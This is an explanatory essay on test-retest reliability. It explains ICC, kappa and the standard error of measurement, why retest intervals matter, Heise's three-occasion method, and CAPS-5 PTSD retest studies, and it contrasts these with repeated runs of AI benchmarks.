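# Test-Retest Intervals and the Reliability of AI Benchmark Scores

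## Test-retest reliability and the ways an AI benchmark can be repeated

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of a test's scores over time. The same people take the same test twice, and a test-retest coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores agree. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its scores can also vary when the test is repeated, because a model that passes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next.

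Clinical assessment and AI benchmarking report stability differently. In *Lifetime and childhood traumatic experiences as risk factors for persistent post-concussive symptoms* (2026), Remigio-Baker, Kennedy and colleagues assessed US service members with the CAPS-5, a 20-item clinical interview for post-traumatic stress disorder. They described its test-retest reliability as good, with a coefficient of .78. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5 reports an average score of 80% over five runs of SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems. If a service member repeated the interview next month and someone reran the benchmark, what could a reader infer about each new score from the published number?

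The .78 and the 80% are hard to compare as they stand. The .78 measures how well people kept their places relative to one another between two interviews, and is not in points on the scale. It also depends on how long the researchers waited between interviews, which is why professional testing standards call for reporting the interval. The 80% is in the benchmark's own units, but it doesn't show how much the runs varied: five runs at 79, 80, 80, 80 and 81 average 80, and so do five at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. It also describes the model and the software around it as they were when Anthropic ran the test.

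### True score and error

Classical test theory starts from a thought experiment. Imagine that one pupil takes a test over and over, and neither learns from it nor tires of it. Traub and Rowley, in *Understanding Reliability*, draw the result for a made-up examinee: 100 scores with a mean of 19.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The average over endless repetitions of this sort is the examinee's true score, T. The score on any one occasion, the observed score X, differs from it by an error, E:

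X = T + E

If the true score is 19.3, an observed score of 21 contains an error of +1.7.

"True" here means only "average". A pupil who is good at taking tests may score above their real ability every time, and Traub and Rowley count that excess as part of the true score because it does not vary. Similarly, a model that had memorised a benchmark's answers during training would get an inflated score on every run, so the inflation would count as part of its true score.

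Nobody can test one person endlessly, so the theory moves to a group. Errors average out to zero whatever a person's true score, which makes them uncorrelated with true scores, and the variances (average squared distances from the mean) simply add:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of observed variance that true scores account for, Var(T) / Var(X). In Traub and Rowley's example, an observed variance of 100 could consist of 90 from true scores and 10 from error, a reliability of .90, or of 40 and 60, a reliability of .40. The spread of scores from one sitting is the same in both cases, but a second measurement can distinguish them. If it has the same true scores and the same error variance, and its errors are independent of the first ones, the two sets of scores share only T. Their covariance then equals Var(T), and their correlation equals the reliability.

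Retesting can weaken that independence. People who remember and repeat their first answers will also repeat their errors, which is an example of carryover from one administration to the next. If people learn the answers between administrations, their true scores change.

The investigator also partly decides what counts as error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, hold that no definition of a repetition is correct for every purpose. The investigator chooses which conditions may vary (items, occasions, raters), and the true score is an average over those conditions. Someone who wants to know whether scores would be similar on another day, but computes a coefficient from a single sitting, has left variation between days out of the error and will probably overestimate the reliability.

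### The ICC, the standard error of measurement and kappa

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from differences between test-takers rather than from disagreement between their repeated scores. If three people score 10, 20 and 30 on a first test and 12, 18 and 30 on the second, each person's two scores differ by at most two points, while the people are roughly ten points apart from one to the next. The ICC, in its simplest, one-way form, is .99. If the three instead score 18, 20 and 21 and then 20, 18 and 21, their repeated scores differ by the same amounts as before, but the people differ much less from one another, and the ICC falls to .33.

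The standard error of measurement is the typical spread of one test-taker's scores over repetitions, in score points. In both of those groups it is about 1.2 points. Lee and Harris note that this statistic is relatively insensitive to who takes the test, which makes it the more useful one for judging a single score. A reader who knows the standard deviation (SD) of a group's scores can work it out from a reliability coefficient:

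standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If the CAPS-5 scores in some group had a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of .78, the standard error of measurement would be 4.7 points. Both a patient's old score and new score carry that error, so the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points from measurement error alone. A patient whose score moved by six points in a month might not have changed. This calculation also assumes that the reliability is still .78 when the two assessments are a month apart.

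Kappa is the counterpart for classifications, such as a diagnosis. It measures the agreement between two classifications, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose 100 people each have two interviews, 50 receive the diagnosis at each interview, and the two results match for 80 people. Chance alone would produce 50 matches, so kappa is (.80 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .60. If only 10 people receive the diagnosis at each interview, chance would produce 82 matches, and 90 actual matches would give a kappa of only .44.

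Scores can have a high ICC even if they seldom repeat exactly. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three language models each graded 996 short answers three times. The GPT model's ICC for a single run was .935, yet exact agreement between its runs averaged .361. Most discrepancies must have been small, since the mean difference was .242 on a scale from 0 to 4.

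The same study gives an ICC of .977 for the average of the GPT model's three runs. Averaging k runs raises a single-run reliability r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), the formula that Traub and Rowley give for lengthening a test. With r = .935 and k = 3, the result is .977. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported reliability is for a single run or for an average of several. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) treats the single-run figure as the realistic one for a system that processes each input only once.

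An ICC for a human test compares people, but an ICC for an AI benchmark often compares something other than models, such as questions. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, compare the variance between questions, which reflects their difficulty, with the variance between one AI agent's repeated attempts at the same question. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for such agents, the ICC ranged from .304 to .774 depending on the model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found ICCs from .59 to .95 on a code benchmark.

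Suppose one model always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another always solves 60% and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40%. Both have an expected score of 80%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variance from the choice of questions "data variance" and the variance from sampling a model's answers "prediction variance". The first model has a data variance of .16 and a prediction variance of zero, so its ICC is 1. The second has a data variance of .06 and a prediction variance of .10, so its ICC is .375. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the first model's score would be the same on every run, while the second's would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. An ICC of .78 for a clinical interview is therefore not comparable to an ICC of .78 for an agent, because the first measures how well the interview distinguishes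 people and the second measures how consistently the agent passes or fails the same questions.

### Kinds of reliability coefficient

A test-retest coefficient compares scores from the same test on two occasions. An alternate-form coefficient compares scores from two versions of a test with different items of the same kind and difficulty. An internal-consistency coefficient, such as Cronbach's alpha, needs only one sitting and compares the parts of the test with one another. An inter-rater coefficient compares different raters' scores for the same performance.

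These coefficients reflect different sources of error, so they are not interchangeable. Traub and Rowley would expect a higher coefficient from giving the same test twice, a week apart, than from giving alternate forms two months apart, because the second design adds new items and more time for people to change. Using alternate forms, they estimate a reliability of .63 for the mathematics scores of 199 eighth-grade students.

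### What happens in a benchmark run

A run is one complete pass of a model through a benchmark. Software called the harness puts each item into a prompt (the text that the model receives). The model builds its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of weighted possibilities. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. If the model is working as an agent, the harness also supplies tools and lets the model act over many turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that mistakes can then compound. Finally, a scorer grades the result. The scorer may be code, such as a set of software tests, another model or a person.

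Changing any of these parts can change the score even when the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line coding tasks, with a harness called mini-SWE-agent. That run was by Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard. Anthropic ran the same configuration and got 83%. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88%. Fable's safeguards had blocked 20.9% of the trials and passed them to an older model.

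### Ways to repeat a benchmark

A snapshot is a dated model version whose weights do not change. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a different snapshot.

| Repetition | What varies | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, same settings | Any randomness left in the sampling, the computation or the scorer | Unchanged |
| New sampling seed | The random choices in producing answers | Unchanged |
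| New training seed | The random choices in training, and so the model itself | Changed |
| Later date | Time, and whatever the provider has altered meanwhile | Unchanged only if the name still leads to the same snapshot |
| New snapshot | The model version | Changed |

AI researchers apply the psychological term "test-retest reliability" to repetitions with no waiting period. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses it to mean consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and parameters. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also uses the term for repeated administrations, and its figures differ by interface. GPT 5.3 Instant's reliability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 99.1% through the programming interface and 90.9% through the chatbot.

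Some repetitions rerun the scoring but not the tested model. *ListQA*, a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, uses a language model as judge. *ListQA* (2026) had the judge score the same answers from three models five times. No model's overall score varied by more than .0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, although 10 to 14% of the individual answers did not get the same score every time. This kind of repetition is closer to an inter-rater coefficient than to a retest, because it checks the scorer.

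"Seed" also needs care, since it can refer to different random choices. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports two kinds. With the weights fixed, three sampling seeds gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30 mathematics problems and 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83. Training the model three separate times gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points. These estimates are imprecise because each comes from only three repetitions, and they do not establish that training matters less than sampling. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, a new seed means a fresh draw of test items, so its ICC of .949 over 20 draws is closer to an alternate-form coefficient than a test-retest one. Usage may become more consistent. Consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards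 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards institute.

Repeating a benchmark at a later date is the closest equivalent to how psychologists measure test-retest reliability. *GardenBench* (2026) gives the same model the same prompts at the same time on different days. Its full set of tests costs less than $50 to run, which is cheap enough for daily use. But a tester who calls the model by an alias may unknowingly get a different snapshot on the later date.

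There are three views on what a report of stability must contain. The first is that it must give the retest interval, because a coefficient for agreement over time has no definite meaning unless the reader knows how much time passed. The second is that a model with fixed weights does not change between tests, so repeated runs provide all the information a delayed retest would. The third is that time is one condition among several, and a report should state every condition that varied between repetitions.

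## The case that a retest coefficient cannot be read without its interval

The rule about intervals comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three US organisations publish the book jointly: the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). NCME describes it on its *Testing Standards* web page as the "gold standard in guidance on testing".

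Standard 2.19 of the 2014 edition says that testers should clearly describe each method they used to quantify reliability, and a comment on it adds that those who tested people twice should give the interval between the administrations. The 2014 edition also calls it unacceptable to state simply that the reliability of a test's scores is .90. Its example of a better report explains that the .90 is a correlation between two forms of the test, which 400 tenth-grade students from five middle-class suburban schools in New York State took on successive days.

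The comment does not prescribe a length for the interval, but the committee's definition of a replication offers some guidance. It requires the administrations to be independent, with no expected change in the attribute between them. The acceptable interval therefore depends on the attribute. Scores from two successive days count as replications for a trait, which is a lasting characteristic, but not for a state such as mood or hunger. A state can change quickly, so each score describes the person only on that occasion. Many attributes fall somewhere between the two, including the post-traumatic symptoms that the CAPS-5 measures.

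Suppose someone scores 20 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday. If the test measures reading ability, at least one score probably contains a large error, but if it measures hunger, both may be accurate. A researcher who computed a reliability coefficient from many such pairs of hunger scores would be treating real changes in hunger as measurement error. A reader who has the coefficient but not the interval can't tell whether this happened.

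### What a retest correlation contains

The equation X = T + E describes one occasion. People may change between two occasions, so each occasion needs its own true score:

X₁ = T₁ + E₁

X₂ = T₂ + E₂

Suppose that the variance of true scores is the same on both occasions, that the variance of errors is too, and that errors have no relation to true scores. The covariance of the observed scores then has two parts:

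Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(T₁, T₂) + Cov(E₁, E₂)

Dividing everything by the variance of observed scores turns the left-hand side into the retest correlation, r. On the right, true scores make up a share of that variance equal to the reliability, and errors make up the rest. This gives:

r = (reliability × stability) + (1 − reliability) × correlation of errors

Stability is the correlation between people's true scores on the two occasions. It is 1 if people keep their relative positions, even if lessons have raised every true score by five points. It falls when some people change more than others.

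The second part of the sum is carryover, such as errors that people repeat from memory. Carryover makes the two sets of scores agree more closely without making them more accurate.

If stability is 1 and the errors are independent, r equals the reliability, as in the simple theory. Otherwise the two are equal only by chance. Both conditions depend on the interval. People have more opportunity to change over a year than over a day, but they are less likely to remember their answers.

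### Three tests with a coefficient of .80

A published retest correlation of .80 could come from any of these studies:

| What happened between the tests | Reliability | Stability | Correlation of errors | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed or remembered their answers | .80 | 1 | 0 | .80 × 1 = .80 |
| A long gap, in which some people changed more than others | .90 | .89 | 0 | .90 × .89 = .80 |
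| A short gap, after which people repeated some of their errors | .70 | 1 | .33 | .70 + .30 × .33 = .80 |

The differences matter to anyone who uses the scores. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in all three studies. The change from first score to second then has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points in each, so we cannot use this figure to tell the studies apart either, although its causes differ. If nobody changed or remembered anything, all of the variation is measurement error. After the long gap, error alone would produce a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, and real change accounts for half of the variance in the differences between scores. After the short gap, memory has made the scores look steadier than they are. If the same people returned after forgetting their answers, error would produce a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

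Suppose a patient's score on one of these tests drops by nine points. On the test with a reliability of .90, that is twice the standard deviation of the error, which is fairly good evidence of a real improvement. On the test with a reliability of .70, it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation, and the patient may not have changed at all. The published coefficient is .80 in both cases. A clinician who knew whether the retest took place an hour or a year after the first test would at least know which explanation to suspect.

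The interval matters even more to someone who wants to know how long a score will remain informative. Suppose the test with a reliability of .90 and a stability of .89 keeps losing stability by the same proportion over each further period of the same length. If the original gap was three months, scores a year apart would correlate at about .56. If it was one week, scores a year apart would have almost no correlation. A reader who has only the .80 cannot tell which forecast applies, however precisely the researchers estimated it.

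*On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (2025) examines the same two sources of bias in simulations that varied the sample size, the stability of true scores and the dependence between errors. As the equation implies, less stable true scores led to underestimates of reliability, and dependent errors could make an unreliable measure look reliable. For example, a test with a reliability of only .50 would have a retest correlation of .80 if its errors correlated at .60.

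*On the Unreliability of Test-Retest Reliability* concludes that even slight departures from the assumptions can cause significant inaccuracies, and that the coefficient may be unsuitable for practical use, particularly where traits vary over time or testers do not control the conditions. Simulations can show how much bias a given departure would cause, because the researcher sets the true reliability in advance, but not how large the departures are in real tests. The paper notes that researchers rarely check.

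### How coefficients vary with the interval

According to the equation, coefficients should usually fall as the gap grows, since people change more and remember less. Some studies fit this pattern. *Multimodal immersive trail making-virtual reality paradigm to study cognitive-motor interactions* describes virtual-reality versions of a pencil-and-paper test in which people connect numbered circles in order. The virtual-reality versions had an ICC of about .6 after about 12 weeks, while the one that uses a headset had an ICC of at least .75 after about two weeks.

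We can't attribute the whole difference to the ten extra weeks, because the samples were small and some of the middle-aged participants had taken part in cognitive training during the 12 weeks. The researchers also suspected that people had more to learn from a first attempt in virtual reality than from one on paper, because paper was already familiar. This learning could lower the coefficient if some people learned more than others.

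*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* reports a much longer gap. The test has a knowledge part and a cognitive ability part, and 62 candidates took it. Thirty conscripts went on to train as cyber soldiers, and 27 of them repeated the test about 15 months later, just before finishing their training. The retest correlation was .60 overall, .64 for knowledge and .57 for ability. Cronbach's alpha, from the first sitting alone, was .79 for knowledge and .86 for ability.

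The .60 may reflect fifteen months of training in which the conscripts learned different amounts. A reader who saw only the coefficient might conclude instead that the test was poor. If alpha were the true reliability and there were no carryover, the stability of knowledge would be .64 / .79, or about .81. But alpha leaves out day-to-day error, so it may overstate reliability. The 27 retested conscripts also came from a selected group, and selection often narrows the range of scores, which lowers correlations. With so few people, the estimate is also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval around .60 runs from roughly .28 to .80. Knowing the retest interval keeps a reader from simply blaming the test, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the shortfall came from learning.

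The most direct study of the question, Wyse's (2020) *How Days Between Tests Impacts Alternate Forms Reliability in Computerized Adaptive Tests*, found a different pattern in reading and mathematics tests for school students. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers, so two sittings work like two forms of a test rather than the same paper taken twice. The coefficients were highest when the second test came at least two to three weeks after the first. They were often similar at longer intervals, but students' ability tended to grow. Wyse therefore recommended retesting shortly after three weeks for tests like these.

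If memory makes people repeat their errors, fading memory cannot explain why a longer wait would raise the coefficient, because the shortest gaps would then have the highest coefficients. The students who retook the test within days may have been unusual. A teacher might order a quick retest because a student had obviously not tried the first time, and pairs of scores like that would agree poorly. Wyse found that average ability on the first test and student demographics made little difference, which counts against some versions of this explanation, but effort could still differ between students with similar ability and demographics.

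This difficulty affects any study that relies on people who happened to take a test twice. *Estimating Test-Retest Reliability in the Presence of Self-Selection Bias* (2024) points out that applicants decide whether and when to retake an admissions test. Those who retake it are typically unrepresentative of all applicants, and differences in how much they have learned may grow with time. The paper develops corrections, including weighting the sample, and evaluates them on real and simulated data based on more than 40,000 people who repeated an English proficiency test.

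Grouping people by the time between their tests does not solve the problem. In *Alternate Forms Test-Retest Reliability and Test Score Changes*, Liao and Qu (2010) did this for the speaking and writing parts of TOEIC, an English test, with bands such as 1–30 days and 31–60 days, and judged the coefficients reasonably high. A coefficient for each band is more informative than one for everybody. However, if people choose their own retest dates, those who return within a month may differ from those who wait two, and comparing bands would mix the effect of time with differences between people. Researchers could avoid this by assigning intervals at random.

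These findings support requiring retest coefficients to be reported with their intervals, but they don't support a simple rule for adjusting a coefficient for its interval. The virtual-reality test had a higher coefficient at two weeks than at 12 weeks, whereas for the school tests a gap of three weeks was better than a few days.

### What makes an interval appropriate

*We need more replication research* gives the usual advice, which is to choose a gap long enough for memory and practice effects to fade but too short for respondents to mature or for events to change them. In terms of the equation, researchers should wait until errors no longer correlate and retest before stability has fallen much below 1.

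There may be no interval long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that what the test measures stays the same. People may remember a five-question mood scale for weeks, while their moods change within hours. An alternate form can help, since people can't repeat remembered answers to questions they haven't seen, but differences between the two sets of questions add a new source of error.

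Health researchers have turned the advice into a grading scheme. In 2018 COSMIN, an international initiative that develops consensus standards for health measures, published a checklist for judging the quality of retest studies. Reviewers give separate grades for whether the patients were stable between the two measurements, whether the interval was appropriate and whether the test conditions were similar. The lowest grade becomes the grade for the whole study.

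COSMIN treats a missing interval less severely than the word "uninterpretable" would suggest. If a report does not state the interval, reviewers grade that point "doubtful". They reserve "inadequate", the lowest grade, for an interval that was inappropriate. A study's overall grade is the lowest it receives on any point, so a study with an unstated interval can't do better than "doubtful".

The checklist also assesses the interval separately from the stability of the patients. A study gets the top grade for stability only if it provides evidence that patients did not change, and a lower one if reviewers only have reason to assume it. This is sensible because a two-week interval could suit people with long-standing joint stiffness but not people recovering from surgery. Evidence of stability is hard to get, though. Researchers often ask patients whether they feel they have changed, and their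 answers are also prone to error.

An interval of about two weeks is common for questionnaires that patients fill in, but it is a convention rather than a finding about memory or illness. The virtual-reality researchers saw no clear convention for the ideal interval. *Assessing Test-Retest Reliability of Psychological Measures* argues more broadly that many psychological studies assess test-retest reliability in ways that do not suit their own aims or the intended use of the tool.

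The intended use affects which interval is best. A clinician who wants to know how much error is in today's score needs a gap over which patients are unlikely to change. An employer who selects trainees now for jobs that start next year needs to know how stable people's rankings are over a year, including any real change. The employer might get a lower coefficient from the same test, but it would be the right one to use.

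### Whether a missing interval makes a coefficient uninterpretable

The 2014 Standards are less strict than the case so far, which suggests that a coefficient without an interval is close to worthless. They caution against inferring that a retest after days or weeks is always better than an internal-consistency coefficient. Where past experience or theory gives good reason to expect that scores will not change, testers may reasonably assume that scores are the same across occasions and skip the retest study. If testers can sometimes do without a second occasion, then not knowing the interval before it can't always make a coefficient worthless.

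A vocabulary test for healthy adults might have a reliability of .90 and use a different form on each occasion. If the stability of vocabulary over a year were .98, the retest correlation would be about .90 after a week and .88 after a year, so a reader who did not know the interval would lose very little. If mood had a stability of .50 over a week, an equally reliable mood scale would have a retest correlation near .90 after a few minutes, provided that people did not repeat their errors, and .45 after a week. The mood scale's coefficient would be nearly impossible to use without the interval.

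A reader can also draw limited conclusions when the attribute is less stable. If there is no carryover, r is the reliability multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so a coefficient of .80 means a reliability of at least .80, whatever the interval was. If people did not change but may have repeated some of their errors, the reliability is at most .80. Both conclusions ignore sampling error, which can be large in a small study. A reader who can rule out neither change nor carryover cannot set a limit in either direction.

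So it is too strong to call every retest coefficient without an interval "uninterpretable", though the word is close to accurate when the attribute changes easily and the test is easy to remember. Assuming that the trait is stable solves only half the problem. Adults' vocabulary will hardly change between morning and afternoon, but people who take the same vocabulary test twice in a day will remember many of their answers. A missing interval is harmless only if the reader has reason to think that people changed little and did not repeat their errors.

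The people who ran the study should supply those grounds. Under the Standards, testers may set aside a possible source of error, but they should identify it and explain why they treat it as negligible. If a report gives neither the interval nor such a reason, readers have to guess at facts the researchers had in their records. Stating the interval takes only a few words, so leaving it out is hard to defend even for a very stable trait.

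### Whether knowing the interval is enough

A more serious objection is that the interval does not separate reliability from stability and carryover. Suppose a report gives a retest correlation of .80 after two weeks. The test's reliability might be .80, with no change or carryover. It might also be .90 with patients who changed, or .70 with patients who remembered their answers. Change and memory could also offset each other, since a reliability of .80, a stability of .90 and an error correlation of .40 also give .80. Two scores per person provide only one correlation, which depends on all three unknowns. Knowing that 14 days passed makes some combinations more plausible, but it cannot determine which one is correct.

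The sociologist David Heise proposed a way out in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (1969), which is to test people three times. Call the correlation between the first and second scores r₁₂, between the second and third r₂₃, and between the first and third r₁₃. If errors are independent, each correlation is the reliability multiplied by the stability over that gap. If change also accumulates step by step, the stability from the first occasion to the third is the product of the two shorter stabilities:

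r₁₂ = reliability × stability₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × stability₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × stability₁₂ × stability₂₃

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Suppose that r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both .80 and r₁₃ is .71. The reliability is then .64 / .71, or .90, and the stability over each gap is .71 / .80, or .89. These are the values for the long gap in the table above. If the test had a reliability of .80 and nobody's true score changed, r₁₂ and r₂₃ would still be .80, but r₁₃ would also be .80, and so would the result of the formula. The third test can distinguish these two cases because real change accumulates over time, whereas independent error is as large between neighbouring occasions as between distant ones.

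The method depends on three assumptions. Reliability must be the same on all three occasions. Errors on different occasions must be independent of one another and of true scores. And once someone's true score on the second occasion is known, their true score on the first must add no information about their true score on the third.

Memory can break the assumption about errors in a way that the correlations cannot reveal. In the test with a reliability of .70 whose users repeated some of their errors, the errors might correlate at .33 between neighbouring occasions but only .03 between the first and third. If nobody changes, the three correlations are again .80, .80 and .71, and Heise's formula gives a reliability of .90 instead of .70.

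The assumption about history is also doubtful for many symptoms. Some people's symptoms rise and fall around a steady personal level, so a patient who is unusually well in March may be back at January's level by May. If the reliability is .90 and the stability is .89 between any two of the three occasions, all three correlations are .80. The formula then estimates the reliability as .80 instead of .90, because it counts the temporary ups and downs as error. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* found that even minor violations of the assumption can cause a large bias.

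The same paper found that the estimates can be very imprecise, especially when stability is low. In the example above, if r₁₃ were .05 too low or too high by chance, the estimated reliability would be .97 or .84 instead of .90. If the stability over each gap were only .50, the same errors in r₁₃ would produce estimates of 1.16, which is impossible for a reliability, and .74.

Assuming equal reliability on every occasion is a particular problem when something happens to people between the tests. In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera applied three-occasion methods to a knowledge test that 74 adults took once before training in a family planning method and twice afterwards. Training can widen the differences between people's true scores. If, for example, the error variance stays at 10 while the true-score variance rises from 40 to 90, the reliability rises from .80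 to .90, and no single figure is correct for all three occasions. Valera also used a version of the method by Wiley and Wiley (1970), which allows reliability to change because it assumes only that the error variance is constant.

Even with three occasions, a reader needs the intervals to judge whether the assumptions are believable. Repeated errors would be a serious concern if the tests were on successive days. Spacing the tests six months apart would reduce that concern, but would leave more time for the lasting changes and temporary setbacks that the formula can confuse with error. R Documentation's *heise*, the manual page for a program that does the calculation, shows that the program uses the first, middle and last occasions by default when there are more than three. Accepting that default also sets the intervals, so the user should report them with the result.

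## What CAPS-5 reliability reports say about the interval

Post-traumatic symptoms are less stable than a lasting trait but more stable than a passing state. The interval is therefore important in a CAPS-5 retest study, because readers cannot assume either that patients stayed the same or that they changed. Some CAPS-5 researchers report the interval carefully, others leave it out of their abstracts, and several later papers repeat only the reliability coefficient.

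### From answers to a score

Staff at the National Center for PTSD, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, created the CAPS-5. An interview takes 45 to 60 minutes, according to the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies' web page *Clinician Administered PTSD Scale (CAPS-5)*. The interviewer asks how often the person has had each of 20 symptoms in the past month and how intense it was, then combines the two answers into a severity rating from 0 (absent) to 4 (extreme). The ratings add up to a total between 0 and 80. Other versions ask about the past week or the worst month since the trauma.

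Diagnosis follows a separate rule, which counts a symptom as present if its rating is at least 2. *Validation of the PCL-5 in Dutch trauma-exposed adults* lists the requirements as at least one intrusion symptom (such as nightmares about the event), one avoidance symptom, two negative changes in thinking or mood and two symptoms of heightened arousal, along with significant distress or impairment.

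The total can therefore stay nearly the same while the diagnosis changes, or change a lot while the diagnosis stays the same. A patient might have a total of 35 and only one avoidance symptom, rated 2. If the next interviewer rates that symptom 1 and everything else the same, the total falls by one point but the patient no longer meets the criteria for the diagnosis. Another patient's total could drop from 60 to 40 without changing the diagnosis.

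### Four retest studies

In *The Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale for DSM-5 (CAPS-5)*, Weathers, Bovin and colleagues (2018) introduced the interview and evaluated it in two samples of US military veterans, with 165 and 207 people. *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale* (Cwik, Spies and colleagues, 2025) is the German translation's largest test in ordinary clinical care, with 288 people, 227 of them members of the German army. In *Validation of the French Version of a Structured Interview*, Rivest-Beauregard (2021) studied 161 French speakers, nearly all of them from outpatient PTSD clinics in France. In *A Psychometric Evaluation of the Revised Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale*, Jackson (2023) tested a revised interview, the CAPS-5-R, on 73 community members who had lived through various kinds of trauma.

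| Study | People with a second interview | Interval | Second interviewer | Kappa for diagnosis | ICC for total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weathers and colleagues | US veterans; number not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | .83 | .78 |
| Cwik and colleagues | 87 of 288 | One week, according to the methods | Different | .70 | .92 |
| Rivest-Beauregard | 75 of 161 | 31 days on average | Same | 1.00 | .94 |
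| Jackson | Community members; number not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | .73 to .79, depending on the scoring rule | .86 |

Rivest-Beauregard's thesis also mentions a Turkish study with a 15-day interval. The study's evidence for stability is McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who changed in one direction with the number who changed in the other. If 20 people newly met the criteria for a group of symptoms at the second interview and another 20 no longer met them, the test would show no difference, although 40 people had changed. A non-significant result therefore shows that the overall rate held steady, not that individuals got the same result twice, and it can't go in the table as a coefficient.

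### The German week

Cwik and colleagues give the interval once, in describing their statistics, where they say the second interview came "1 week after" the first. They report no average or range for how long patients actually waited, so the week is best read as the planned interval. Actual waits can be much longer than planned. Rivest-Beauregard planned second interviews after one month, but the 100 people interviewed again waited 47 days on average, with a standard deviation of 35.7 days. If the German patients were late too, some of the "one-week" retests may have taken place after two or three weeks.

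The article gives enough detail to check the kappa. Of the 87 people with two interviews, 55 received the diagnosis both times and 21 received it neither time. Seven people gained the diagnosis at the second interview and four lost it. The two results matched for 76 people, or 87.4%.

To find the agreement expected by chance, we need the overall rates. The first interviews diagnosed 59 of the 87 people and the second interviews diagnosed 62. If the two results had nothing to do with each other, both would be positive for 48.3% of people (59/87 × 62/87) and both would be negative for 9.2% (28/87 × 25/87), which makes 57.6% in all before rounding. So:

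kappa = (.874 − .576) / (1 − .576) = .70

This matches the published figure, but with 87 people the estimate is not very precise. The approximate 95% confidence interval of .54 to .87 includes the US figure of .83, so the two kappas give little reason to think that the German interview is less stable.

The ICC of .92 for the total score can be turned into a standard error of measurement, using the formula from the discussion of classical test theory. German total scores had a standard deviation of 16.31 points:

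standard error of measurement = 16.31 × √(1 − .92) = 4.6 points

The difference between two interviews would then have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points from error alone, and about one patient in twenty would have scores that differed by 13 points or more without any real change. These figures are more useful to a clinician than the label "nearly perfect agreement" that Cwik and colleagues attach to the ICC. A fall of eight points after a few sessions of therapy would be weak evidence that the therapy was working.

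The standard error of 4.6 points is approximate, partly because the standard deviation comes from 269 people, not just the 87 who had a second interview. The ICC is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval of .87 to .95 corresponds to standard errors from about 5.9 down to 3.6 points.

### The French month

Rivest-Beauregard's thesis reports the interval more fully than the Standards require, giving the planned wait, the actual wait and its spread, and a rule for excluding late interviews. Because the CAPS-5 covers the past month, Rivest-Beauregard excluded anyone who came back 21 days or more after the planned date. This removed 25 of the 100 people and left 75, who had waited 31 days on average (SD = 6.89 days).

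The kappa of 1.00 means that all 75 people got the same diagnosis twice. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only 5 of the study's 161 participants did not have PTSD. If the 75 were typical, about two of them lacked the diagnosis, and the kappa depends heavily on those two. If one of them had received the diagnosis at the second interview, 74 of the 75 results would still have matched, but kappa would have dropped to .66. The German study was a much harder test of whether the interview can consistently tell people with PTSD from people without it, because about a third of its participants did not have the diagnosis.

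The thesis also reports an ICC of .94 for the total score, higher than the ordinary correlation of .90 between the two sets of scores. Apart from rounding, an ICC for a single interview should not exceed that correlation, but an ICC for the average of two interviews can. Averaging two interviews would raise a single-interview reliability of .89 to .94, so the French figure probably describes such an average. Patients usually have one interview at a time, so .89 would be the relevant number for them.

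Cwik and colleagues do not specify which form of ICC they used, and they report no ordinary correlation from which readers could infer it. If their .92 also describes an average of two interviews, the figure for one interview is .85, and the standard error of measurement is 6.3 points instead of 4.6. Readers need to know the form of ICC as well as the interval, and researchers can state either in a few words.

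### The days that two interviews share

Most tests have people do something at the time of testing, but the CAPS-5 covers the previous month, so two interviews can cover some of the same days. If we count a month as 30 days, interviews a week apart share 23 days, or 77% of the period, and interviews 31 days apart share none. In the French study, someone who came back after 24 days, about one standard deviation earlier than average, would have been asked about only six of the same days.

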